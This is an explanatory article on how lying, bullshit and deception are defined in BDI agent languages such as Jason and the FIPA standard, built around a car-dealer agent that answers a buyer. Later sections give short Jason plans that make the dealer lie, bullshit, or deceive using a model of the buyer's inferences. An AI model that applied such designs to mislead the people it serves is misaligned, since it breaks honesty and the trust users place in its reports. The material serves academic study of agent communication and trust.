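# Lies, bullshit and deception in agent programming languages

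## Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions, and how they send messages

The basic units of agent-oriented programming languages are agents, which are programs that hold explicit beliefs, pursue goals and send each other messages. Most of these languages follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, in which these three attitudes are data structures that determine what the program does next. Anyone with access to such an agent can read its beliefs and compare them with what it tells others. Researchers have used this comparison to define lying, bullshitting and deceiving as different acts, though they disagree about several of the definitions.

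Suppose a buyer asks a car-dealer agent whether a certain car is accident-free. If the dealer believes the car has been in a crash and answers yes, it is lying. If it has no information about the car's past and answers yes anyway, most formal accounts call the answer bullshit. The dealer might also believe the car has been in a crash and reply, truthfully, that it passed its inspection last month. If it sends this reply because it expects the buyer to conclude that the car is accident-free, the reply is deceptive although it contains nothing false.

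The lying dealer, the bullshitting dealer and an honest dealer with a clean record on file would all send the same one-word answer, so the message alone can't distinguish them. They differ in what they believe when they answer and, in the inspection case, also in how they think the buyer reasons. We would have to guess at this with a human dealer, but with a BDI agent we can find much of it by querying a database. Researchers have programmed the car dealer in Jason, a widely used platform for building such agents.

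### Plans and intentions

The model goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explained practical reasoning in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. He described intentions as partial plans that a person has committed to. Georgeff and Lansky implemented these ideas in the Procedural Reasoning System in 1987. In 1996 Rao simplified that system into a small logic-based language, AgentSpeak. Jason is an interpreter for an extended version of AgentSpeak.

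Beliefs are the agent's information about its surroundings and itself. Desires appear in the code as goals: `!sold(c7)` is the goal of getting car c7 sold, and `?price(c7,P)` is the goal of looking up its price. An intention is a course of action that the agent has already taken on, which the interpreter keeps as a stack of partly executed plans. The plans themselves come from the programmer. Working out a plan from first principles at run time is often too expensive, so the agent picks from a library of recipes. Here is one such recipe in Jason:

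```
+wants(B,Class)                  // triggering event: this belief has just arrived
  :  for_sale(Car,Class)         // context: must hold given current beliefs
     & not reserved(Car)
  <- +offered(Car,B);            // body: first make a mental note,
     .send(B,tell,for_sale(Car,Class)).     // then send a message
```

Capitalised words are variables. When the agent comes to believe `wants(ann,estate)`, the interpreter collects the plans whose triggering event matches, discards those whose context fails, and turns one of the rest into an intention. It then carries out one step of one intention and starts the cycle again, beginning with the inbox. The agent sends the message to Ann solely because an intention has reached the line with `.send` in it. The agent's belief that the car is for sale affects this only because the programmer put it in the context.

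These languages are used mostly in universities and research groups, where work on them continues. According to the Jason release notes (2024), version 3.3 moved the platform to Java 21 and gave each agent a lightweight thread, so that a single system can run thousands of agents. In 2026 Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues presented AgentSpeaX, an extension they worked out for Jason, with new message types that let one agent ask another to explain a past action. The explanation draws on what the agent actually did.

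### Believing, disbelieving and not knowing

An agent's belief base holds facts such as `inspected(c7)`, and also rules in the style of the logic programming language Prolog:

```
sound(C) :- inspected(C) & not defect(C).
```

An agent that stores `inspected(c7)` and nothing about defects can derive `sound(c7)` from this rule, so it counts as believing `sound(c7)`. Believing ψ means being able to derive ψ from the belief base, whether or not ψ is stored there as a fact.

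The `not` in the rule is negation as failure. The query `not defect(c7)` succeeds whenever the agent cannot derive `defect(c7)`, which is much weaker than believing that the car has no defects. Jason expresses that belief with a second operator, `~`, called strong negation. The query `~defect(c7)` succeeds only if the agent holds or derives an explicit belief that `defect(c7)` is false. With both operators, an agent can be in any of three states about a proposition ψ.

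| State of the agent | Can it derive ψ? | Can it derive ¬ψ? |
|---|---|---|
| believes ψ | yes | no |
| believes ψ false | no | yes |
| ignorant about ψ | no | no |

A rule can derive ignorance from the failure of the other two:

```
unknown_history(C) :- car(C) & not clean(C) & not ~clean(C).
```

The condition `car(C)` only picks out a particular car before the negations apply. A conscientious agent might use such a rule to decide when to ask somebody better informed, but the bullshitting dealer satisfies the rule and answers yes.

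Distinguishing lying from bullshitting requires the second operator. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming Language* (Vieira, Moreira and colleagues, 2011; work first published in 2007) formalises a core language in which beliefs are positive facts only and the negation sign in a plan's context means failure to derive. In that language, the dealer who believes the car has crashed and the dealer who has no idea would both simply fail to derive `clean(c7)`. Lying would be indistinguishable from bullshitting unless the programmer invented a separate predicate for crashed cars.

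Even with strong negation, how we judge an agent depends partly on how its programmer wrote its rules. The rule for `sound` uses `not defect(C)`, so a dealer that knows nothing about defects in c7 believes that c7 is sound. If it tells the buyer so, it is saying what it believes. If the rule used `~defect(C)` instead, the same dealer with the same facts would have no belief about whether c7 is sound, and the same message would be bullshit.

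Definitions in this field use a shorthand. $B_a(\psi)$ means that agent $a$ believes ψ, and $I_a(\psi)$ that $a$ intends ψ to be the case. The operators nest: $B_a(B_b(\psi))$ means that $a$ believes that $b$ believes ψ, and $I_a(B_b(\psi))$ that $a$ intends $b$ to believe ψ. One has to watch where the negation sign stands. $B_a(\neg\psi)$ is disbelief, the `~` of Jason, whereas $\neg B_a(\psi)$ is mere absence of belief, the `not`. Ignorance is then

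$$\neg B_a(\psi) \land \neg B_a(\neg\psi).$$

*Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) uses the same notation for belief and nested belief and defines a state of ignorance. But it also gives its agents a rule by which ¬ψ follows whenever ψ cannot be derived. If that ¬ is strong negation, none of the agents can be ignorant of anything, since failing to derive ψ would already amount to believing it false. The charitable reading is that ¬ is the weaker negation.

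It is harder to tell from a program what an agent intends ($I$) than what it believes ($B$). In the notation, an agent intends a state of affairs, but an intention in Jason is a stack of plans, and a plan that sends a misleading message need not contain any goal about what the buyer will believe. The dealer's code may list a `.send` as one step towards `!sold(c7)`, in which case only the programmer may have intended to mislead the buyer.

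### Where a belief came from

Jason attaches a source to every belief. Moreira, Vieira and Bordini (2012) recall in *Speech-Act Based Communication* that they introduced these labels when they were working out how agents should process messages and realised that an agent had to keep track of who had sent what. For example, `clean(c7)[source(percept)]` is a belief the agent got by perceiving its environment, `source(self)` marks a mental note the agent made while executing a plan, and `source(dealer)` marks something the dealer told it. A belief can have several sources.

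The labels matter only if a query mentions them. The query `clean(c7)` succeeds whatever the source of the belief, while `clean(c7)[source(percept)]` succeeds only if perception is among the sources. Vieira and colleagues illustrate this with one plan that applies only if the agent itself has seen the drowning person and another that requires two named witnesses. If the programmer leaves the label out of a plan, the agent acts on what other agents tell it exactly as it acts on its own observations.

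Different senders can also contradict each other. If one agent reports `clean(c7)` and another reports `~clean(c7)`, both can end up in the buyer's belief base. The buyer then believes ψ and also believes that ψ is false, which is a fourth state not shown in the table. Definitions of lying tend to assume that agents don't hold contradictory beliefs. If a lie is saying what one believes to be false, an agent in this state that passes on `clean(c7)` would be lying even though it also believes what it says.

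### A tell message, step by step

In speech-act theory, which the philosophers Austin and Searle developed, an utterance is an action, and understanding it includes knowing which kind of action it is. Each agent message has both content and a performative, a label such as tell, ask or achieve that identifies the kind of action. Jason takes most of its performatives from KQML, an earlier language for communication between agents.

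Vieira and colleagues define the performatives through an operational semantics, that is, a set of rules that specify how the agent's data change from one step to the next. Suppose the dealer's current plan has reached the line `.send(buyer,tell,clean(c7))`. The following rule, slightly simplified here, then applies, with its conditions above the line and the resulting transition below:

$$\frac{\mathit{next} = \mathtt{.send}(r, p, \psi) \qquad p \notin \mathit{Questions}}{\langle ag, C, M\rangle \longrightarrow \langle ag, C', M'\rangle}$$

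Here $ag$ is the agent's program (its beliefs and plans), $C$ holds its intentions, events and pending actions, and $M$ holds its mail. A prime marks a component that the step changes. The first condition is that the next action in the selected intention is a `.send` with addressee $r$, performative $p$ and content ψ. The second is that the performative is not a question, because a question also suspends the intention until a reply arrives. If both conditions hold, the message enters the outbox and the `.send` disappears from the plan. Since $ag$, which includes the dealer's beliefs, does not appear in any condition above the line, the rule applies whether the dealer believes `clean(c7)`, disbelieves it or knows nothing about it.

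Another rule models the network by moving the message from the dealer's outbox to the buyer's inbox and replacing the addressee's name with the sender's. The dealer does not fill in the sender's name itself, so in this semantics it can misreport the car's history but cannot impersonate another agent.

At the start of one of its cycles, the buyer picks the message from its inbox and applies a test called SocAcc, short for "socially acceptable". The buyer's designer must supply this yes-or-no function, which takes the sender, the performative and the content. If it returns no, the buyer discards the message and keeps no record that the dealer made the claim. If it returns yes, the buyer adds `clean(c7)` to its belief base, labelled with the dealer as source. This addition also creates an event that the buyer's plans can respond to.

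The buyer now has a belief about the car, and any plan that does not check its source will treat it as fact. In a worked example by Vieira and colleagues, a robot in a helicopter sees a fire spreading south and tells the commander robot, which adds the belief and orders the nearest firefighting robot to the south side. The commander's plan does not check the belief's source, so it would run in the same way if the commander had seen the fire itself, and it would also run if the helicopter robot had seen the fire spreading south but reported that it was spreading north.

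None of the rules for sending a tell tests the sender's beliefs. Other platforms seem to work the same way. For example, the sample send action in the documentation of JaKtA, another BDI language, reads the receiver, the performative and the content and passes them on. Earlier semantics for KQML had made the sender's belief a precondition of tell, but Vieira and colleagues focused on the receiver. They also objected that conditions on mental states mean little when nobody can determine what an arbitrary piece of software believes. This is true of a legacy program inside an agent wrapper, which has no belief base to inspect, but an AgentSpeak agent does have one, so the objection did not rule out adding a test for AgentSpeak agents.

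A programmer can put the sincerity test into a plan instead. Vieira and colleagues give a small protocol by which two agents come to share a belief P. The plan that sends the tell has the context `P[self] & not P[A]`, which means that the agent holds P as a belief of its own and has not yet received it from the other agent, A. Without `P[self]`, the program would still run but would not check sincerity. Oddly, if an agent does not yet hold P when it takes on the goal of sharing P, it adds P to its belief base as a mental note and then sends it, so it is sincere only because it has just adopted the belief it was about to assert.

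### Questions, and what a tell is meant to achieve

Answers to questions depend on the answerer's beliefs. When an AskIf message arrives and passes SocAcc, the interpreter checks the belief base and replies with a tell if the content follows from it. Otherwise it replies with an untell, the performative for withdrawing a claim. According to Jason's documentation, the corresponding askOne works similarly, and the agent normally replies automatically with a matching belief, or with `false` if it has none. A buyer who asks this way gets an answer from the dealer's belief base, so a programmer who wants the dealer to lie has to get around the default. Jason allows this. Since version 2.0, according to its release notes, a configuration setting has named the file of plans that implement the performatives, and a programmer can substitute a different file.

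The automatic answer is `false` both when the dealer believes `clean(c7)` is false and when it knows nothing about the car, so a buyer who takes the reply at face value will conclude in either case that the car has crashed. To tell the two cases apart, the buyer has to ask a second question, about `~clean(c7)`.

Vieira and colleagues allow two readings of what the sender of a tell intends. They write that the sender *s* intends the receiver *r* "to believe (that s believes)" the content. This is $I_s(B_r(\psi))$, an intention about the receiver's view of the world, if the bracketed words are left out, and $I_s(B_r(B_s(\psi)))$, an intention about the receiver's view of the sender, if they are included. Jason's documentation contains both readings. In its list of performatives, the sender of a tell expects the receiver to add the content to its belief base with the sender as source, which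 is the first reading. Its page about annotations follows the second, explaining the label `source(ag)` as a record that *ag* told this agent that *ag* believed the content. *Communication in AgentSpeak*, the guide to another AgentSpeak implementation, SPADE-BDI, describes a tell as informing another agent "about a belief" without specifying whose belief it is.

In practice, the interpreter adds ψ itself, and only the source label reflects the other reading. One reading can give a true belief while the other gives a false one. Suppose a mistaken record has convinced the dealer that the car had crashed, and the dealer tells the buyer that the history is clean. The buyer ends up with a true belief about the car and, if it also assumes the dealer is sincere, a false belief about what the dealer believes.

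Vieira and colleagues take the label as only an indication that the sender believed the content at the time of sending, unless something guarantees that agents are truthful. Their semantics provides no such guarantee. They leave the programmer to decide how benevolent or self-interested an agent is and how far it trusts what others tell it.

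## Sincerity as a condition for asserting something

In Jason, an agent can send a tell message whether or not it believes the content. But agent languages took the idea of a performative from speech-act theory, in which someone who asserts ψ expresses the belief that ψ. Some designers of agent languages adopted a stricter rule, under which an agent cannot assert ψ unless it believes ψ.

### Expressing a belief and having it

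In *Speech Acts* (1969), Searle listed the conditions for asserting a proposition ψ without defect. The speaker must have evidence for ψ, and it must not be obvious to both parties that the hearer already knows ψ. The speaker must also believe ψ, which Searle called the sincerity condition. Finally, the utterance must count as an undertaking that ψ describes how things are, which makes it an assertion rather than, for example, a question. Searle noted that asserting, unlike arguing, does not require an attempt to convince anyone.

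There is a good case for making belief part of the definition of assertion. Imagine a dealer who tells a buyer, "The car is accident-free, but I don't believe it is." Both parts could be true, since the dealer's records may wrongly show an accident, yet the statement is absurd. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox, after G. E. Moore. The absurdity is easy to explain if asserting that the car is accident-free expresses the belief that it is, because the dealer then expresses a belief and denies having it. The link with belief also explains why assertions are useful to a buyer who can't see the car's records but can learn what the dealer concludes from them. Lying depends on this link too, since a lie works only if the hearer takes the statement as a sign of what the speaker believes.

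However, all of this concerns the belief a speaker expresses, and people can express beliefs they don't have, just as they can express regret they don't feel. Searle held that an assertion counts as an expression of belief whether or not the speaker has the belief. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) quotes a later wording, in which the speaker "commits himself to a belief" in what he asserts.

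Searle and Vanderveken (1985) turned the theory into a formal logic in *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic*. They divide a speech act into a force and a propositional content, much as an agent message divides into a performative and a content. "You will leave the room" and "Leave the room!" have the same content, but the first is a prediction and the second is an order. They then set out the conditions under which an act with a given force succeeds. A successful assertion must express a belief, but the speaker does not have to hold that belief. An insincere assertion is therefore defective but still successful. On this view, the lying dealer has asserted that the car is clean, so the buyer can later hold the assertion against the dealer.

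Kent Bach and Robert Harnish, in *Linguistic Communication and Speech Acts* (1979), defined assertion entirely in terms of expressed attitudes. To assert ψ is to express the belief that ψ and the intention that the hearer believe ψ. A speaker expresses an attitude by intending the hearer to take the utterance as a reason to think that the speaker has it, and by intending the hearer to recognise this intention. The speaker must therefore intend the hearer to think that the speaker believes ψ, roughly $I_a(B_b(B_a(\psi)))$. The speaker must also express the intention $I_a(B_b(\psi))$ but need not have it. The lying dealer meets this definition, and so does the bullshitting dealer, as long as it wants the buyer to take its "yes" as a reason to think that it believes the car is clean.

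### Sincerity as an assumption about the speaker

Researchers formalized the idea when they tried to derive speech acts from a general theory of rational action. In *Rational Interaction As The Basis For Communication*, Cohen and Levesque (1988) argued that a theory of communication does not need speech acts as basic elements. They derived Searle's conditions on requesting from principles of rationality and an account of imperatives. Their theory distinguishes true requests from imperatives that a speaker utters insincerely or not seriously.

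In the version they published in 1990, sincerity is a relation between a speaker $a$, a hearer $b$ and a proposition ψ. In simplified notation:

$$\mathit{Sincere}(a,b,\psi) \;\equiv\; \forall e\,\big(G_a[e]\,B_b(\psi) \rightarrow G_a[e]\,K_b(\psi)\big)$$

$G_a[e]\,\chi$ means that $a$ has the goal of bringing about χ by doing $e$. $K_b(\psi)$ means that $b$ knows ψ, which requires ψ to be true as well as believed. Agent $a$ is sincere towards $b$ about ψ if, whenever $a$ has the goal of making $b$ believe ψ by some action, it also has the goal of making $b$ know ψ by that same action.

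The lying dealer fails this test because, in Cohen and Levesque's theory, an agent's goals must be compatible with its beliefs. A dealer that believes the car has been in a crash cannot have the goal that the buyer know the car is clean, since the buyer can know this only if it is true. The ignorant dealer can pass. As far as it knows, the car may be clean, so it can want the buyer to believe this and be right. Bullshitting is therefore sincere by this definition if the speaker hopes that what it says is true.

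Here sincerity is a property of the speaker, which the hearer has to assume before inferring the speaker's beliefs from an utterance. The semantics that Yannis Labrou and Tim Finin gave KQML in the 1990s instead makes belief a condition of the message type. The sender of a tell must believe the content and know that the receiver is interested. Afterwards the receiver knows that the sender believes the content, but only because a sender without the belief does not meet the conditions for a tell. The receiver does not have to believe the content itself.

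### FIPA's inform

FIPA (2002), the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, made belief a condition of assertion in an industry standard. Its members were companies and universities, and its *Communicative Act Library Specification* defines 22 types of message. Agents don't have to support all of them, but an agent that implements one must follow the definition. The closest equivalent of Jason's tell is inform, which an agent $i$ sends to an agent $j$:

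$$
\begin{aligned}
&\langle i, \mathit{inform}(j,\psi)\rangle\\
&\quad \text{FP: } B_i(\psi) \land \neg B_i(\mathit{Bif}_j\psi \lor \mathit{Uif}_j\psi)\\
&\quad \text{RE: } B_j(\psi)
\end{aligned}
$$

FP stands for the feasibility preconditions, which must hold for the agent to be able to plan the act. $\mathit{Bif}_j\psi$ means that $j$ either believes ψ or believes ¬ψ, and $\mathit{Uif}_j\psi$ means that $j$ is uncertain but thinks one of the two more likely. The preconditions are that the sender $i$ believes ψ, and that $i$ does not believe that $j$ already has a view about ψ, whether firm or tentative. The sender does not have to find out what $j$ thinks. RE stands for the rational effect, the result for which an agent would choose the act. In this case, the result is that $j$ believes ψ, but the sender cannot assume that this will happen.

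FIPA's definition resembles Searle's conditions but differs in several ways. Its requirement that the sender not think the receiver already has a view corresponds to Searle's condition that it not be obvious that the hearer already knows. FIPA has no evidence condition, so a dealer that believes for no reason that a car is clean may inform a buyer that it is. Under a general principle in the standard, an agent that intends to perform an act also intends its rational effect. An agent that informs therefore always intends to convince, whereas Searle's speaker may just be stating something.

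The largest difference concerns sincerity. When FIPA introduces the preconditions, it gives the example that an agent must believe a proposition to "sincerely assert" it, which is uncontroversial. The later explanation of inform omits "sincerely", so an agent can inform another that a proposition is true only if it believes the proposition. This makes belief a condition for every assertion, not just sincere ones.

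### What happens to the lie

Suppose the buyer asks whether car c7 is accident-free, using the standard's message type for yes-or-no questions, query-if. The preconditions of query-if include having no view on the question, so the dealer can conclude that the buyer has none. Whether the dealer can answer with inform now depends on what it believes. Let ψ be `clean(c7)`, and let the dealer $d$ believe that the car has been in a crash:

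1. The dealer believes ψ is false: $B_d(\neg\psi)$.
2. The standard's logic of belief does not allow contradictory beliefs, so the dealer does not believe ψ: $\neg B_d(\psi)$.
3. Informing the buyer that ψ requires $B_d(\psi)$, so the act is not feasible.
4. By another principle of the standard, every agent believes that if an act has taken place, its lasting preconditions hold. The dealer is aware that it does not believe ψ, so it must also believe that it has not informed the buyer that ψ.

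The dealer's software can still send a message with the label inform and the content `clean(c7)`. The buyer would receive the message and might well buy the car. But under the semantics, the message does not count as an inform, and none of the standard's other 21 message types describes the lie.

What the dealer can properly send depends on its state of belief:

| The dealer's view of ψ | Answers open to it |
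|---|---|
| believes ψ | inform ψ |
| believes ψ false | inform ¬ψ, or refuse |
| uncertain, but thinks ψ more likely | inform the buyer that it thinks so, or refuse |
| no view | inform the buyer that it has no view, or refuse |

The dealer can give answers about its own uncertainty because agents in this logic always know their own attitudes. If the dealer thinks ψ is likely, it also believes that it thinks so, and can inform the buyer of that. FIPA provides the answer "refuse" for an agent that has no knowledge of the matter or does not want the other agent to learn what it believes.

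If the dealer has no view and says yes anyway, $B_d(\psi)$ is again false, so no inform takes place. The semantics therefore provides no way to distinguish this bullshitting dealer from the lying one. The sincerity condition also does not rule out misleading answers. A dealer that replies that the car passed its inspection last month can meet every precondition, because it believes what it says. Its reply counts as a proper inform even if the dealer sends it to make the buyer think the car has never crashed.

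The condition also affects promises, because FIPA builds many of its other message types out of inform. An agent agrees to a request by informing the other agent that it intends to carry out the action. Since agents in this logic are never wrong about their own intentions, only an agent that has the intention can agree. If the dealer replies "agree" to an order without intending to deliver the car, it has not agreed. Similarly, a failure message informs the other agent that an attempt did not succeed, so an agent that never tried to deliver the car cannot send one.

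In a footnote, FIPA acknowledges that agents might want to be insincere, for example to protect confidential information, but it puts such cases outside the scope of the specification.

### Why designers wanted the condition

Formal preconditions and effects let an agent plan what to say in the same way as it plans other actions. Suppose the dealer wants the buyer to believe that a car is clean. One principle of the standard is that an agent that intends a result also intends to perform one of the acts it knows to have that result as its rational effect, unless it has a reason not to. The dealer therefore intends to inform the buyer that the car is clean. Another principle is that an agent that intends an act must either believe the act is feasible or intend to come to believe this. If the dealer has no information about the car, this gives it a reason to look up the records before it answers,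 instead of bullshitting.

However, an agent can also make an inform feasible by adopting the belief without any evidence. In the Jason protocol from the previous section, for example, an agent adds P to its belief base just before sending it. The definition of inform allows this because it lacks Searle's evidence condition.

Receivers gain as well. When the buyer observes an inform with the content ψ, the standard entitles it to two conclusions:

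$$B_b(B_d(\psi)) \qquad\text{and}\qquad B_b(I_d(B_b(\psi)))$$

The buyer may believe that the dealer believes ψ and intends the buyer to believe ψ too. It can form these beliefs without reasoning about the dealer's character, and it can use the dealer's beliefs to predict what the dealer will do next. According to FIPA, whether the buyer goes on to believe ψ depends on how far it trusts the dealer's "sincerity and reliability".

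The buyer can sensibly ask whether the dealer is reliable, because a sincere dealer can still be wrong about the car. But if only a sincere agent can inform, the buyer has no reason to wonder whether an inform was sincere. The obvious interpretation is that the buyer observes only a message labelled inform and has to decide whether an inform really took place. In that case, the buyer still has the same doubt about the dealer's honesty, and if it takes the label at face value, it credits the dealer with a belief that the dealer may not have.

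### Negotiation and commerce

The sincerity condition suits agents that are trying to help each other, and a false answer from such an agent is usually a fault. Much of FIPA's approach came from the language Arcol. *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals* submitted Arcol for standardisation, together with three protocols for cooperative reactions. All four were parts of ARTIMIS, a system based on a theory of communication and cooperation.

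In 1998 Munindar Singh, a computer scientist who works on agent communication, objected that Arcol's sincerity requirement makes the language unusable where agents cannot take sincerity for granted. Agents using Arcol must make only sincere contributions and may assume that others do the same, which he argued rules out electronic commerce and, more broadly, "negotiation of any kind". Sakama and colleagues quote this argument at the start of their work on dishonesty. In his 2018 lecture slides, *Service-Oriented Computing*, Singh still described the FIPA semantics as incorporating assumptions of sincerity and cooperation.

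Bargaining shows why requiring sincerity is a serious problem. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 9,000 for a car, and the dealer asks for its limit. If the buyer answers 8,000, its message is not an inform, because the buyer doesn't believe it. The buyer can refuse to answer, but a refusal can also give a secret away. If most dealers that refuse to discuss a car's history have something to hide, buyers will soon learn to treat a refusal as a confession. Some agents can therefore keep a secret only by saying something false.

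FIPA mentions bargaining in a note for future extension, attached to the act of accepting a proposal. An agent may bid one price but be prepared to accept another, so negotiators may not fully intend their opening bids. The definitions do not provide for such bids.

The standard's definitions can be defended as rules, which a dealer breaks by lying under the label inform, much as a chess player breaks the rules by moving a rook diagonally. Chess needs no name for that move, and on this view the standard needs none for the lie. This is a reasonable defence of having a standard, but it does not answer Singh, because a buyer usually cannot inspect what the dealer believes, whereas both chess players can see an illegal move. Even when someone can inspect the dealer's beliefs, the label "non-compliant" does not distinguish a lie from bullshit or a programming error. Studying how agents lie, or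 building agents that cope with liars, requires finer distinctions.

### Relaxing the condition

A FIPA message type for lying would give the lie away by its name, because FIPA requires the name of a newly registered act to be an English word or abbreviation that suggests its meaning. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, reports a more general form of this problem from Elizabeth Sklar, Simon Parsons and M. Davies, who modelled lying in dialogues between agents in 2005. Performatives are public, so an agent that announces it is lying cannot really lie. Searle and Vanderveken call speech acts of this general type self-defeating, and one of their examples is "I promise you not to keep this promise".

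Sklar and her colleagues therefore kept the public label "assert" and changed the private preconditions behind it. In the original rule, as Heidenreich presents it, agent $i$ may assert ψ to agent $j$ if it has an acceptable argument for ψ, that is, one that survives the counterarguments:

$$(S,\psi) \in \mathit{Acc}(\Sigma_i \cup CS_j)$$

$S$ is the support for ψ, $\Sigma_i$ is what $i$ knows and $CS_j$ is the public record of what $j$ has asserted. For a lie, the condition becomes

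$$(S,\neg\psi) \in \mathit{Acc}(\Sigma_i \cup CS_j) \quad\text{and}\quad (S',\psi) \in \mathit{Acc}(\Sigma_i \cup CS_j \cup J_i).$$

Here $J_i$ contains material beyond what $i$ knows. Suppose the dealer has an insurer's report of a crash, which gives it an acceptable argument that the car is not clean. If it adds the invented claim that the report was about another car, it can argue that the car is clean, and may assert this. In both cases, the assertion adds ψ to the public record of what $i$ has asserted. The dealer also has to remember which inventions it used with which buyer, so that it doesn't contradict itself later.

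This change keeps the message type and its public effect, and gives up only the link between asserting and believing. But it still doesn't make bullshit possible. A dealer that knows nothing about the car has no argument that it is clean, so it can't assert this under the original rule, and no argument that it isn't, so it can't lie about it either. Heidenreich points out that the rule also doesn't mention any intention to deceive.

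Jeremy Pitt and Abe Mamdani had already argued for relaxing the sincerity condition in a 2000 paper on the legal aspects of communication between agents. Their title describes a move from the sincerity condition to "ethical" agents. Such a move would keep sincerity as a standard for judging agents without making it part of the definition of a message.

Churn-Jung Liau's logic of trust, from 2003, makes a similar separation precise. In his system, as Sakama and colleagues summarise it, uttering ψ does not imply believing it. An agent that utters ψ while believing ¬ψ is an intentional liar, and one that utters ψ without believing it is an irresponsible liar, a wider category that also includes the bullshitter. An honest agent is one that never utters anything it does not believe. A hearer $i$ has what Liau calls cautious trust in a speaker $j$ about ψ if

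$$B_i\big((\mathit{Utt}_j(\psi) \rightarrow B_j(\psi)) \land (B_j(\psi) \rightarrow \psi)\big),$$

where $\mathit{Utt}_j(\psi)$ means that $j$ utters ψ. In words, the hearer believes that if the speaker utters ψ, then the speaker believes it, and that if the speaker believes ψ, then ψ is true. Liau considered this too strict as a general requirement for trust and worked with a weaker notion, but the formula shows what is at stake in the FIPA standard. The belief that speakers believe what they say is one that a hearer in Liau's logic may hold about one speaker and not about another. In the standard, every agent holds it about every sender of an inform.

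So a language designer has to choose whether to make sincerity part of the act. If it is, the receiver can infer what the sender believes from the message type alone, and a planner can use this, but the theory doesn't cover liars and bullshitters. The alternative is to define the act without any condition on belief and then classify each use of it by what the speaker believes, as Sakama and colleagues do when they define sincere communication as communicating something one believes. The receiver then needs some other reason to think that the speaker is sincere. Jason's tell is already defined without a condition on belief.

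## Lying, bullshitting and deceiving programmed in Jason

Jason doesn't require an agent to believe what it sends in a `tell` message, so a programmer can build a lying agent without changing the language. In *Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages* (*Proceedings of the 20th International Trust Workshop*, 2018), Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues programmed lying, bullshitting and deceiving this way. They gave a car dealer agent a few beliefs, had a buyer agent question it, and defined each act by comparing the dealer's answers with those beliefs.

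Both the distinction between lies and bullshit and the idea of programming dishonest BDI agents predate the work of Panisson and colleagues. *Truth, Lies and Bullshit* (Caminada, 2009) follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt in separating lies from bullshit in multi-agent systems. Caminada's liar has access to the truth, while his bullshitter lacks the knowledge to support what he says. Panisson and colleagues remark that their definition of lying resembles his. *Towards deception in agents* (2003) describes a BDI test-bed whose agents ranged from benevolent to selfish and could send each other deceptive information. Some had mood swings when deceived, and others hardly reacted. The test-bed measured how trustworthiness affected a group's performance, whereas Panisson and colleagues were more interested in what makes a message a lie, bullshit or part of a deception.

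### Three definitions

An agent lies if it tells another agent ψ while believing ¬ψ. It bullshits if it tells another agent ψ while believing neither ψ nor ¬ψ. It deceives if it tells another agent ψ in order to make that agent believe a φ that the deceiver believes to be false.

Panisson and colleagues spell out the conditions for each act in a table of its own, covering both the dealer and the buyer. Combined and simplified, the three tables look like this:

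| | Lie | Bullshit | Deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer believes | ¬ψ | neither ψ nor ¬ψ | ¬φ |
| Dealer sends | ψ | ψ | ψ |
| Dealer knows of the buyer | it wants an answer about ψ | it wants an answer about ψ | it will infer φ from ψ |
| Buyer believes | neither ψ nor ¬ψ | neither ψ nor ¬ψ | φ follows from ψ |
| Buyer wants | an answer about ψ | an answer about ψ | an answer about ψ |
| Buyer asks | whether ψ | whether ψ | whether ψ |

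Lies and bullshit differ only in the top row, which the buyer can't see. The deception column doesn't include the dealer's own view of ψ, so a deceptive message can also be a lie or bullshit. On this reading, it can also be true.

Some of the conditions describe the car-dealing scenario more than the acts. A dealer that falsely claims a car is safe is still lying if the buyer never asked or already believes the car is unsafe. For lies and bullshit, the essential comparison is between the message and the dealer's belief base when the dealer sends it.

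This comparison is easy to write as the context of a Jason plan. For example, a programmer who wanted a dealer to lie about safety and bullshit about speed could write:

```
+!answer(B,safe(C)) : ~safe(C)
  <- .send(B,tell,safe(C)).          // a lie

+!answer(B,fast(C)) : not fast(C) & not ~fast(C)
  <- .send(B,tell,fast(C)).          // bullshit
```

The lying plan requires an explicit belief that the car is unsafe, whereas the bullshitting plan requires that the dealer can derive neither answer.

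A lazier programmer could leave the contexts out:

```
+!answer(B,P) <- .send(B,tell,P).
```

This dealer says yes to everything, so it tells the truth about a car it believes to be safe, lies about one it believes to be unsafe, and bullshits about one it has no information on. To classify its answers, an auditor would need both the program and a record of the belief base at the time of each message, since the dealer may learn more about a car afterwards. If it bullshits about a car's safety on Monday and discovers a defect on Tuesday, Monday's answer is still bullshit rather than a lie.

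### "I don't know"

Suppose the dealer believes that a car is unsafe and, when the buyer asks, answers "I don't know". Panisson and colleagues count this answer as a lie. The dealer has claimed to be ignorant about ψ, the proposition that the car is safe. This claim is false because the dealer believes ¬ψ, and a dealer that is aware of its own beliefs also believes that the claim is false.

The condition about awareness matters in Jason. In FIPA's logic, agents always know their own attitudes, but a Jason agent has explicit beliefs about its ignorance only if its programmer provides for them. One rule that would do this is

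```
~unknown(safe(C)) :- safe(C) | ~safe(C).
```

This rule makes the dealer believe that the car's safety is not unknown to it whenever it believes the car is safe or believes it is unsafe. Without such a rule, the dealer may be unable to derive either `unknown(safe(renault))` or its strong negation. Its false "I don't know" would then be bullshit under a literal reading of the definitions. That would be odd, because the dealer has all the information it needs to answer truthfully. It seems better to assume that agents can inspect their own beliefs.

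Refusing to answer is different, because a dealer that refuses hasn't claimed anything. If the dealer really has no information about what the buyer asks, "I don't know" is the honest answer.

### What the dealer records about the buyer

The dealer can lie or bullshit without knowing how the buyer thinks, but to deceive the buyer about φ by telling it ψ, the dealer needs some reason to expect that the buyer will infer φ from ψ. Panisson and colleagues therefore give the dealer a theory of mind, a set of beliefs about what another agent believes, wants and infers.

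Two predicates represent what the dealer thinks the buyer believes and wants. If the dealer's belief base contains `believes(buyer,safe(renault))`, the dealer believes that the buyer believes the Renault is safe, or $B_d(B_b(\mathit{safe}(\mathit{renault})))$ in the notation used so far. If it contains `desires(buyer,safe(renault))`, the dealer believes that the buyer wants the Renault to be safe.

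The Jason interpreter treats `believes(buyer,safe(renault))` as an ordinary fact with no connection to `safe(renault)`, so the dealer can store it alongside `~safe(renault)` without a contradiction in its belief base. A successful liar needs both beliefs, because it has to keep its own view of the car separate from the view it has given the buyer.

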